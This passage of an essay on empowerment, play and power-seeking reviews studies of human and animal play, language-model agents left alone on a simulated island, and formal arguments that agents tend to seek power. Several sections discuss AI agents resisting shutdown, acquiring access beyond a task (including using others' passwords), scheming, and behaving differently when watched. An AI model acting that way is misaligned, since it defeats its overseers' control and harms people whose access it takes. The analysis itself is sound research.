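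### Players who like useful things

Psychologists have used games to test whether people seek empowerment. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who made nearly 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and can create up to 720 elements by combining what they have. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

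The team measured an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make, rather than in bits. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to one, a UFO. Players couldn't see these numbers, so the team used a neural network to approximate what players might guess from the meanings of the words.

Players favoured combinations likely to produce useful elements. In the statistical model that best fitted their choices, empowerment had a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements. Some of empowerment's weight reflected a preference for combinations likely to work. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures, and based empowerment on the game's actual rules, its weight was 0.08. This effect is small, but with so much data it is very unlikely to be due to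 chance. Players were also more likely to continue after making an element with many uses, whereas recent success in itself made them more likely to stop.

In a follow-up, 97 people played a simplified version called Tiny Alchemy, and 98 played Tiny Pixels, which had the same rules but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in Tiny Alchemy and −0.05 in Tiny Pixels, so the preference disappeared when players couldn't guess what an element might be good for.

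Brändle and colleagues interpret the preference as an intrinsic drive. The online players earned nothing, which rules out money as the motive. But the goal of the game is to discover elements, and players who want to discover many should make the ones that lead to others, so the preference could be entirely instrumental. It clearly had instrumental value in the follow-up, because the experimenters paid players for new elements. Players of Tiny Alchemy behaved much as the unpaid players had. A better test would tell players they had one move left and let them choose between making "human" and "alien". Anyone who still preferred "human" would be choosing options they could never use, although they might simply like humans better than aliens.

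*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested language models on the game, with instructions to discover new elements. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, found 177. Empowerment had almost no influence on most models' choices, but it influenced o1's choices more than people's. Since the models were given a goal, this suggests that o1 planned better, rather than that it had a stronger intrinsic preference for having more options.

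### Children and adults in an open world

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) gave people less guidance. In their study, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 young adults played Crafter for up to 20 minutes. A video explained the controls, but the players saw no score and received no goal. For comparison, the team trained one kind of agent to seek novelty, another to visit varied states and a third to collect achievements, with 13 runs of each. A fourth kind acted at random.

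The team then calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were, and information gain measured how new the player's actions and their results were. For empowerment, the team used the one-step version, calculated it from what had happened when that player tried each action, and summed it over all the situations in the game.

Adults had more empowerment than the children and every kind of agent. Among people, entropy and empowerment both correlated with more achievements, but information gain didn't. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may guide an agent better at the start and empowerment may guide it better later.

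The link between empowerment and achievement comes partly from how empowerment was calculated. The team treated a player's inventory as part of the situation, and actions the player had never tried added little to the total. Players who collected more kinds of item therefore had more situations counted, and they also unlocked more achievements. The correlation would appear even if players only wanted to make tools and never thought about their options. Many also knew roughly which items were useful, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

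None of the agents in this study trained on empowerment. Ji and colleagues later trained an agent on empowerment in their own version of the game, but they didn't compare it with people.

### One general drive or many specific ones

Like the people who played Tiny Pixels, a newborn animal doesn't know what anything is for. Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI and the brain, disagree about whether a general drive for empowerment could still explain play.

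An animal can't learn by trial and error that play-fighting will help it years later. Cannell regards empowerment as a general stand-in for such distant benefits, because an animal that tries to keep its options open will tend to acquire abilities that turn out to be useful. In this view, fun is largely what it feels like to be curious and to pursue options.

Cannell's example is a young dog and a young cat that developed a chasing game. The dog tries to catch the cat and hold it down, and the cat tries to get away. Being pinned deprives the cat of options, so it runs, while controlling the cat gives the dog more options. Cannell argues that a single drive explains this more simply than a separate instinct for each situation would. That drive doesn't explain why the animals avoid hurting each other, which Cannell attributes to something like empathy.

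Byrnes objects that nobody can tell whether a skill is empowering without knowing what lies ahead. Lock picks could be useful in a city and useless weight on a mountain. An adult can reasonably guess what the day will bring, but an infant has no basis for a guess. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Byrnes concludes that evolution gave each species specific urges, such as to stand, to grasp or to play-fight, which the young have before they have any evidence that these things are useful.

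Cannell replies that the estimate only has to use what the animal knows now. A newborn would therefore start by gaining control of its own limbs, and the same drive would produce flapping in a bat and flailing in a baby. Cannell and Byrnes agree that play-fighting is partly inborn and partly learned. Byrnes also expects that a baby with an unfamiliar gripper on its hand would eventually learn to use it through something like general curiosity.

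Experiments on animals mostly support Byrnes on play-fighting. Rats without a cortex still want to play, although calculating future options would presumably require one. Cannell answers that rats depend on the cortex less than people do. That is a fair reason not to extend the finding to humans, but it doesn't help explain play in rats.

The details of play are also too specific for a general drive to explain. Playing rats aim for the nape, although pinning a partner by the shoulder would restrict its movements just as well. Rats also play more after a few hours alone and less after puberty, even though wrestling gives them about as much control as before.

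Self-handicapping is the hardest fact for Cannell's account to explain. A young rat that climbs onto its opponent with all four feet has less control over the next few seconds, though it may have more over a week if its partner keeps playing. Cannell could appeal to a longer horizon, but the rat would then have to look so far ahead that Byrnes's objection fully applies. If we can choose the horizon after seeing the behaviour, we can make empowerment fit almost anything.

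The cat raises a similar problem because, by Cannell's own account, it sometimes ambushes the dog. If it ran only to avoid losing its options, it could stay on top of a cupboard instead.

A general drive looks more plausible for object play. Monkeys opened puzzles that contained nothing, and mice undid changes an experimenter had made to their lights. An inherited urge specifically to open hasps seems unlikely. But White's effectance is a desire to have effects, and it fades once a situation offers nothing new. An animal that sought empowerment would want the ability to have effects, and would still want it after losing interest in the puzzle. None of the animal experiments in the earlier sections found such a lasting desire.

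### Could empowerment lead to care?

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose that empowerment could lead artificial agents to look after others if the agents had bodies that could break down. Polani, who helped invent the measure, is a co-author.

One argument for empowerment starts from two conditions that all animals live under. An animal is part of the world it acts on, so events can damage its senses, its limbs or its ability to decide. It can also die, and its empowerment is then zero because it can no longer act on anything. An agent under the same conditions would have to keep itself going, and the best general long-term way to do that is to keep many options open.

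Other agents matter because they can widen or narrow an agent's options. Overpowering a neighbour may bring a quick gain, but a neighbour in good condition can share information, pool resources and help in an emergency. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that, over a long enough period, an agent does better by protecting others' ability to act. They add that an agent that learns to predict and coordinate with a partner may begin to treat the partner as part of itself, in which case its care would be more than a means to an end.

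The paper reports no experiment, and the evidence it cites is mixed. In one study, an agent gave up some freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. Its objective, related to empowerment, had no term for helping, but the designers had included the pet's states among those used to calculate it. In another study, two agents both had to keep their bodily states in balance to survive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition didn't help. They helped only when the designers made the partner's needs part of the agent's own drive, which counts against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce helping.

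Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated agents with linked bodies that each seek their own empowerment. They joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic cord and let each agent control one pendulum. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and held it there, while the cord restrained the weaker one. When the two were about equally strong, both could get upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated a weak one.

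The stronger agent helped only if the team changed that agent's objective to the other agent's empowerment. The weaker agent could then get upright with much less strength than it otherwise needed. Without this change, cooperation in these simulations depended on a balance of strength.

This isn't a fair test of the whole proposal. The pendulums couldn't break or die, and the agents looked only 1.3 seconds ahead, while Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care to arise over long periods between agents that can be harmed. A better test would make the agents vulnerable to damage, have them look further ahead, and keep one agent much stronger. It would then show whether the stronger agent began to help without a change to its objective.

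Even if empowerment did lead an agent to help others, the help might last only as long as it served the agent's own options. Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly man who charges its battery and fixes its wheels. Its options depend on his health, so it has a reason to keep him well. If he becomes bedridden and someone else takes over the repairs, the robot loses that reason just when he needs the most care. The suggestion that partners become part of the self is meant to solve this problem, but it has the least evidence of any part of the argument.

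Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being corrected or shut down. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. But switching an agent off reduces its empowerment to zero, so the drive that is supposed to make it care also gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

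## Observations of AI agents left without a task

Designers who use exploration bonuses or empowerment still choose what to reward, even if it is only novelty or control. In 2025 and 2026, several teams worked more like field biologists, giving agents built on language models somewhere to act but no task and recording what the agents did. The most detailed of these studies, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), left thirteen agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each.

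### Thirty hours on an island

Each agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7 and connected to a simulated body. It received the position, size and colour of every object as text. Its six commands let it walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. The island had flat-topped hills, a column called the Spire that was too tall to jump onto, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, but the agents had to discover this.

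Each session started with the single word "Begin", and there was no score, reward or goal. Every hour, the team put the objects back in their original places and cleared the agent's conversation. The underlying model never changed, so an agent could carry forward only what it had saved in its workspace, mainly a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques.

Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, by stacking cubes against it or by using the rock as a step. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. One spelled its name, Eko, in 31 cubes, mounted the ring on a hill as a basketball hoop, and bowled the rock at ten cubes set out as pins. Another drew a figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat, in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Some also spent time doing nothing, replying with a full stop to each automatic prompt to continue.

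Some agents also ran physics experiments. One threw a block straight up while jumping, and it reached 32 units instead of the 26 the agent had predicted. The agent suspected the block had picked up the agent's upward speed. If so, a throw made while falling should not go as high as one made while standing. The standing throw had reached 19.6 units, and the falling one reached 16.3.

The explanation was right, because the simulator adds 35% of the body's velocity to anything the body throws. The human designers hadn't known about this rule because a coding model added it when writing the program. Six of the thirteen agents discovered the rule. They also made mistakes. For example, one decided that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

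### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four features that writers on play have described. One is inventing unnecessary rules, as when an agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way around it without touching the ground. Another is returning to a finished activity and varying it, as when the same agent turned a game of throw-and-catch into several kinds of juggling.

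The agents also seemed to play make-believe. One laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, stood in the four o'clock position as the hour hand. Finally, the agents changed or dropped goals they had set themselves, which the team takes as a sign that they pursued the activity for its own sake.

In the team's most striking example, an agent cancelled its own juggling record. It had logged fifty cycles with two blocks, then noticed that all fifty had taken only 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to come down. Its program had been grabbing most of the blocks back just after releasing them. The agent corrected its notes and tried again with proper pauses, completing ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. A person who did this would seem to care about really being able to juggle, but a coding assistant that has learned to check its test results might do the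 same out of habit.

A language model then read the records of 23 runs and listed 682 episodes with at least one of the four features. The Claude agents averaged 38 episodes each. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 15, and five running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 averaged 22. In a separate comparison of ten-hour records, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each feature as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

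### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the team gave each Claude agent a goal and one hour on a fresh island. For comparison, it gave the same goals to thirteen otherwise identical agents with blank memory files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 (62%) built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 (15%) built more than two; the most was 6 |
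| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one for five-block towers would arise by chance about one time in 25. Twelve cubes are enough for only two such towers, so an agent that built more had to get extra cubes from the rock. To check whether this skill depended on the written notes, the team erased every mention of the technique from one agent's files. Over five repeat tests, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other goals didn't change.

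Another agent had needed 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but took 19 minutes after the team erased its notes on throwing during a jump. But the agent then got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable. Each of these tests used a single agent's memory, so they show that a note can carry a skill but not how often it does.

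Notes could also do harm. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them into position instead. After the team deleted this false note, the agent built significantly taller towers. The agent that drew pictures had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and had told itself not to waste time trying. It never climbed onto a raised platform, although the other agents did so regularly.

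The comparison shows that thirty hours on the island helped, but it does not show that play did, because the beginners had missed both. Play deprivation studies have the same problem when they isolate a rat, which loses company as well as play, so researchers prevent play while leaving the rat some company. A similar control here would be a third group of agents that spent thirty hours carrying out activities copied from another agent's log. They would see much the same things as the free agents without choosing what to do. If they did as well on the tests, the benefit would come from exposure to the island rather than free choice.

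Agents can also make discoveries while working on an assigned goal. One beginner built two five-block towers, said this was the maximum, and looked for things it hadn't tried. It noticed a new cube near the rock, worked out where it came from, and used the technique to build three more towers, all within its test hour.

### What the prompt contributed

The agents had no task, but the main prompt told them to adopt the persona of Eko, which a file described as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. A model that follows instructions well would act curious whether or not it had any curiosity of its own.

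Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more Claude agents without the file, and cut the main prompt to little more than the locations of the workspace and the island's manual. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the full description and still did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. So the description was apparently neither necessary for varied activity nor enough to produce it. But the catalogue of 682 episodes leaves out the five extra runs, so it doesn't show whether those agents invented rules or engaged in make-believe as often.

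Those five agents still received other encouragement. The blank memory file had a place for hypotheses and for what would confirm or refute each one, which invites an agent to experiment. Whenever an agent stopped, it received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The team had added the hourly resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops.

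Young rats play unprompted, and they play more after a few hours without play. If the agents have an urge to play, it seems to need frequent prompting. However, they may have slowed down because language models handle very long conversations badly, not because they lost interest.

The models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about play. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying examples from their training, because the island was new and they learned from it. That is a good argument, but it doesn't explain where the idea of bowling came from, or why an agent alone on an island with some blocks would think of building a monument. Children learn games from other people too, so a borrowed game can still be play, but the choice of game is then better evidence about human culture than about the agent's own drives.

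### Agents that wait, build or philosophise

Agents in a more ordinary setting usually read the available files but did little else. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes ten models acting as self-directed agents with files from public-service scenarios. The agent read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but produced a document or a self-chosen task in only 18.7%, and the study classed 80.3% as idle. In about a third, the agent said it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% of runs in a sandbox without the public-service setting. When given an explicit task, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs.

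Agents left without a task seem to behave according to their setting. In what looks like an office, a model waits for a request as an assistant would, while on an island it acts more like an explorer.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents almost no surroundings. They had a memory store and could send messages to a human operator, and Szeider told them in the prompt that they could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles of thinking and acting. The agents took up projects in all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and in one run with xAI's Grok 4. In one of the o3 runs, the agent designed a variant of an algorithm based on ant trails and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it looked for bugs by imagining the program running.

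All three runs with Claude Opus 4.1 turned into philosophical reflection on the agent's own nature, as did four runs with other models. In the remaining four runs, agents experimented on themselves. One agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, then did something else. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not self-awareness. The prompt also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so the agents did have a hint about what to do.

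It may be impossible to remove every hint about what an agent should do. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which reports on an agent built to set its own tasks, argues that any system prompt, however vague, constrains such an agent's goals. An animal's genes and upbringing also limit its goals. But people who study these agents usually write the prompt, whereas biologists who watch young meerkats don't determine the animals' genes.

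### Choosing between six potions

In March 2026, Molinaro, August and colleagues reported a more controlled comparison between language models and 175 people in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the guess was correct. After 144 free choices, players took a surprise test on all the recipes. People received nothing extra for learning more recipes, so those who did were largely following their own interest.

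Each model played 50 times. One of them, Centaur, is a model that its developers trained on data from psychology experiments.

| Player | Chose the same potion as on the turn before | Correct during free choice | Correct on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
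| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

People typically worked out one recipe after another, then went back over them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and kept making it, which gave it a high success rate but left it unprepared for the test. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the human pattern, but its choices were less varied than people's.

Asking the models to act like university students in a study made little difference. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step made it repeat itself even more often, on 98% of turns. The later GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen version as the human players, also tended to repeat its choices, even when its recipe was wrong.

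Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both this study and the island study. On the island, it showed all four features of play, though less strongly than Opus 4.7. In the potion game, its favourite potion was the first on the list in every run, and it rarely got the recipe right. In another game that Molinaro and colleagues tried, the best strategy was to give up a goal when a better one came along. Sonnet 4.5 switched goals only once in each of ten runs and never in the other thirty. A model can therefore seem to change goals readily in one setting and stick to them in another, so neither result is good evidence of a general preference for variety.

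### The lesson of the signing apes

Lively behaviour has misled psychologists before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers collected such examples without working out how often an ape that signed a lot would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance.

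The psychologist Herbert Terrace had shared the enthusiasm, but he recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues warned against sinister interpretations of AI behaviour, but their warning applies equally to charming ones. In some respects, the island study avoids the problem with the ape-language studies. It counts episodes instead of relying on a few good stories, and each episode must include physical action as well as words. The language model that compiled the catalogue was allowed to report finding nothing. The team also published the full transcripts, so others can check them as Terrace checked his recordings.

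The catalogue has no baseline. Its judge had instructions to look for play, and we don't know how many episodes it would have found among agents doing an assigned job. To check, human observers could score both kinds of run without knowing which was which. The regular messages telling agents to continue may also have worked like the trainers' prompts. In some early runs, agents inferred from nearby files that they were in an experiment and began making notes on what it was testing. The team later blocked access to those files, but an agent that suspects it is being watched may perform for its observers.

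Make-believe is the hardest of the four features to establish. Twelve blocks in a ring count as a clock mainly because the agent wrote that they were one. Summerfield and colleagues point out that pretending means keeping track of who you really are while acting as something else. They doubt the word fits a language model, which can take on any number of roles and may have no underlying identity. An agent playing the hour hand may only be writing the part of a character who pretends.

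The agents' delight at their discoveries is weak evidence for a similar reason. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were consistent and predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session. But promising a $1,000 reward for a task raised its ratings and made the model more likely to choose it, although a model has no use for money. A model's reports and choices can evidently agree because both follow familiar human patterns, whether or not the model wants anything.

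### Playing and wanting to play

Much of what the Opus agents did on the island counts as play by Burghardt's five criteria. They often returned to an activity and varied it, as the fourth criterion requires. Hopping between cubes to avoid the ground clearly differs from ordinary walking, so it meets the third criterion, though the physics experiments look much more like serious research. The agents also chose their own activities, which is enough to meet the second criterion, even if the automatic messages kept them from stopping.

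The agents met the other two criteria almost too easily. They had no food to find and no predators to avoid, so nothing they did was useful for survival and they were always free from hunger and fear. The criteria would be harder to meet for an agent that had to recharge a battery. It would meet them if it bowled when the battery was full and stopped when the charge ran low.

Even a clear case of play would not show that the agent values it, because a behaviour can meet the second criterion just by being voluntary. Experimenters learned more about whether rats value play by making them press a lever for each bout, but the island agents never had to give anything up to play. The team could stop sending the messages and see whether an agent carries on, or make it do some tedious work each time it wants the ring.

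An agent that passed those tests might still care only about the activity and not about being good at it. The agents preserved their techniques carefully, but the memory file included instructions to do so and described their memory as "precious". The team could run a better test by removing those instructions and telling an agent that it had one hour left on the island and that nobody would read its notes again. They could then offer it a second hour of bowling if it deleted what it knew about getting cubes from the rock. An agent that simply liked bowling should accept, while one that valued the ability for its own sake would have a reason to refuse.

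## Whether valuing capability for itself would amount to seeking power

An island agent that refused to delete an ability it would never use again would value capability for its own sake. Whether it would also be seeking power depends on what the ability is and who else is affected. Most writing on AI and power instead concerns agents that want power only because it helps with something else.

### Power as a means

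Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that makes paperclips both have to stay switched on, and both would do better with more money, energy and information. Researchers call these means convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many of these goals, perhaps all, are forms of power or ways of getting it.

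Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the argument into mathematical form. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagine giving an agent many different reward functions and ask how well it could do on each from its present state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state and R is a reward function. V\*(s, R) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

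Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever gets whatever reward that state has, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, it can pick the better of the two, and its POWER is 2/3. With n states to choose from, all one step away, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues then prove that having more options tends to be useful. For example, an agent might reach a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path to a landing with three rooms. It can't turn back, and its only reward comes from the room where it ends up. Four different rewards can be distributed among the four rooms in 24 ways. The best reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so going right is best three times as often as going left.

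The general theorem compares two sets of options when the agent must choose between them. If one set contains a copy of the other, at least as many redistributions of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Being switched off is like the single room on the left, since the agent can never leave that state. If an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and has several other states where it could stay, avoiding shutdown is best for most redistributions. In Pac-Man, for example, avoiding the ghosts is best for most redistributions, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's score.

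These results depend on the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and its policy is optimal. "Most" refers to a count of the ways rewards can be redistributed among states, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they haven't proved it. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

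Seeking POWER isn't always the best policy, even within the model. In one small environment, the first step with more POWER (0.75 against 0.67) is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour on the way to most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument from perfect policies to agents that learn and make mistakes, provided that changing their settings can easily redirect them towards other outcomes.

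### Two ways of counting options

Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine its future state, also increases with the number of options. But it counts every reachable state equally, whereas POWER weights states by how much they would help with possible goals. A key to a hall that contains nothing useful for any of those goals adds to empowerment but not to POWER.

The two measures also grow at different rates. When an agent goes from 8 reachable states to 64, its empowerment doubles from 3 bits to 6. Under the assumptions above, its POWER rises only from 0.89 to 0.98. An increase to 512 states adds another 3 bits of empowerment, but POWER can never exceed 1.

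Turner and colleagues think POWER is a better measure of control than empowerment. Empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and it can fail to capture control over the route. They describe two positions with equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose a good intermediate stop and a good final stop independently. However, POWER depends on which goals we average over. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

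### Objections to the instrumental argument

Tarsney agrees that power is a convergent instrumental goal in some sense, but doubts that this tells us much about what an agent will do. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose the first. If the first position expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

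Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power of all the positions they lead to can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have to choose between two kinds of influence. The first would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

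An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should choose to rule that outcome out, because its chance of success is then 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose to raise that outcome's probability, because the agent's chance of success is then 1/2 instead of 1/3. So neither kind of influence gives both agents more power. This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal.

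Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical and separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that many are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophic risk need the last claim, but often support only the first. For example, Thorstad could use money for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

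Thorstad makes three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to disempower people. Another is that the result depends on how we describe the options. If we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. If that seems absurd because those states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

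The last objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on redistributed versions of them. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, we can swap the two rewards on paper, but that doesn't show that this person could easily have become a robber. Likewise, training might reliably steer an agent away from most of the redistributed rewards that Turner and colleagues count. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training will succeed, and Thorstad offers little evidence that it will. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

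### Power as an end

These objections mostly concern agents that want power as a means. An agent that values reachable states for their own sake can compare any two positions by counting the states it can reach from each, so Tarsney's problem of incomplete rankings doesn't arise for it. We also don't need to guess what most reward functions would favour, because we already know part of what this agent wants. Tarsney briefly considers agents that are intrinsically attracted or averse to power, and suggests treating the two as equally likely if we know nothing about an agent. But we do know something about an agent trained on an empowerment reward.

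Thorstad's question about how far an agent would go remains important, and it depends on how strongly the agent values capability compared with its other goals. Suppose it values each option at

task reward + b × empowerment in bits

where b is the weight it gives to each bit. It can do its task with 8 reachable states, or spend part of its time acquiring extra access, which gives it 64 reachable states but lowers its task reward from 1 to 0.8.

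| | Task only | Task and extra access |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reachable states | 8 | 64 |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Total value if b = 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Total value if b = 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Total value if b = 0.1 and bits above 3 don't count | 1.30 | 1.10 |

The access adds 3 bits, so the agent gives up 0.2 of task reward for it whenever 3b is greater than 0.2, that is, when b is above about 0.067. It would make the same trade again to go from 64 states to 512. If only the first 3 bits count, the extra access adds nothing to the agent's reward, so the agent does the task.

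An agent that wanted access only as a means would behave differently when few tasks remained. If access improved each later task by 0.05, giving up 0.2 for it would be worthwhile with more than four tasks left, but not with only one. The agent with b = 0.1 would take the access even with one task left. It would be acquiring options beyond what the task requires, so it would be seeking power in the broad sense, whether or not anyone else lost by it.

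An agent could come to value power this way even if no designer rewards it for empowerment. Alexander Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, argues that many useful tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or influence, so training will repeatedly reinforce an AI system for gaining it on a user's behalf. He sees "a decent chance" that the system will then seek power for itself as well. In the comments on *Intrinsic power seeking*, a reader paraphrases Turner's clarification that the desire for power would belong to the agent as a whole, not to the parts of the network strengthened by training, which aren't agents with wishes of their own.

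The argument depends on that last step, from gaining power for a user to wanting it for oneself. A related step occurred in a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad describes. An agent had learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. In settings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had apparently become a goal, though keys were originally only a means of opening chests.

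Thorstad doubts that a model with broad knowledge would make this mistake, since any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. But many people keep habits they know are pointless, and a model might too. The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent wanted access or was only drawn to keys. If it was only drawn to keys, it would have no interest in a password that opened the same chest.

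### Skill, knowledge, resources and control over others

In the worked example, the agent could gain the 56 extra states through practice or by using other people's passwords. The number of bits would be the same, but only using the passwords would affect other people. Capability takes several forms, and the two families of reward treat them differently.

| Form of capability | When an exploration bonus rewards it | When an empowerment objective rewards it | When someone else loses |
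|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, such as climbing | While the agent is improving, if the bonus is for learning progress | As long as it makes more states reachable | Mainly when the agents compete |
| Knowledge, such as the way through a building | While the agent is learning it | As long as it gives the agent usable options | When it exposes a secret or an opponent's plans |
| Resources, such as a key | While they are new or lead to something new | As long as the agent has them and can use them | When there isn't enough for everyone |
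| Control over others, such as being able to lock them out | While their reactions are new or hard to predict | When it gives the agent more control over the future | Usually, unless they agree and can change their minds |

Learning can raise an agent's power even if nothing outside the agent changes and it takes nothing from anybody. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five possible final states, two of which require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 0.5. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, it can pick the best of them, and its POWER is 0.75. If it knows how to reach all five, its POWER is 0.83.

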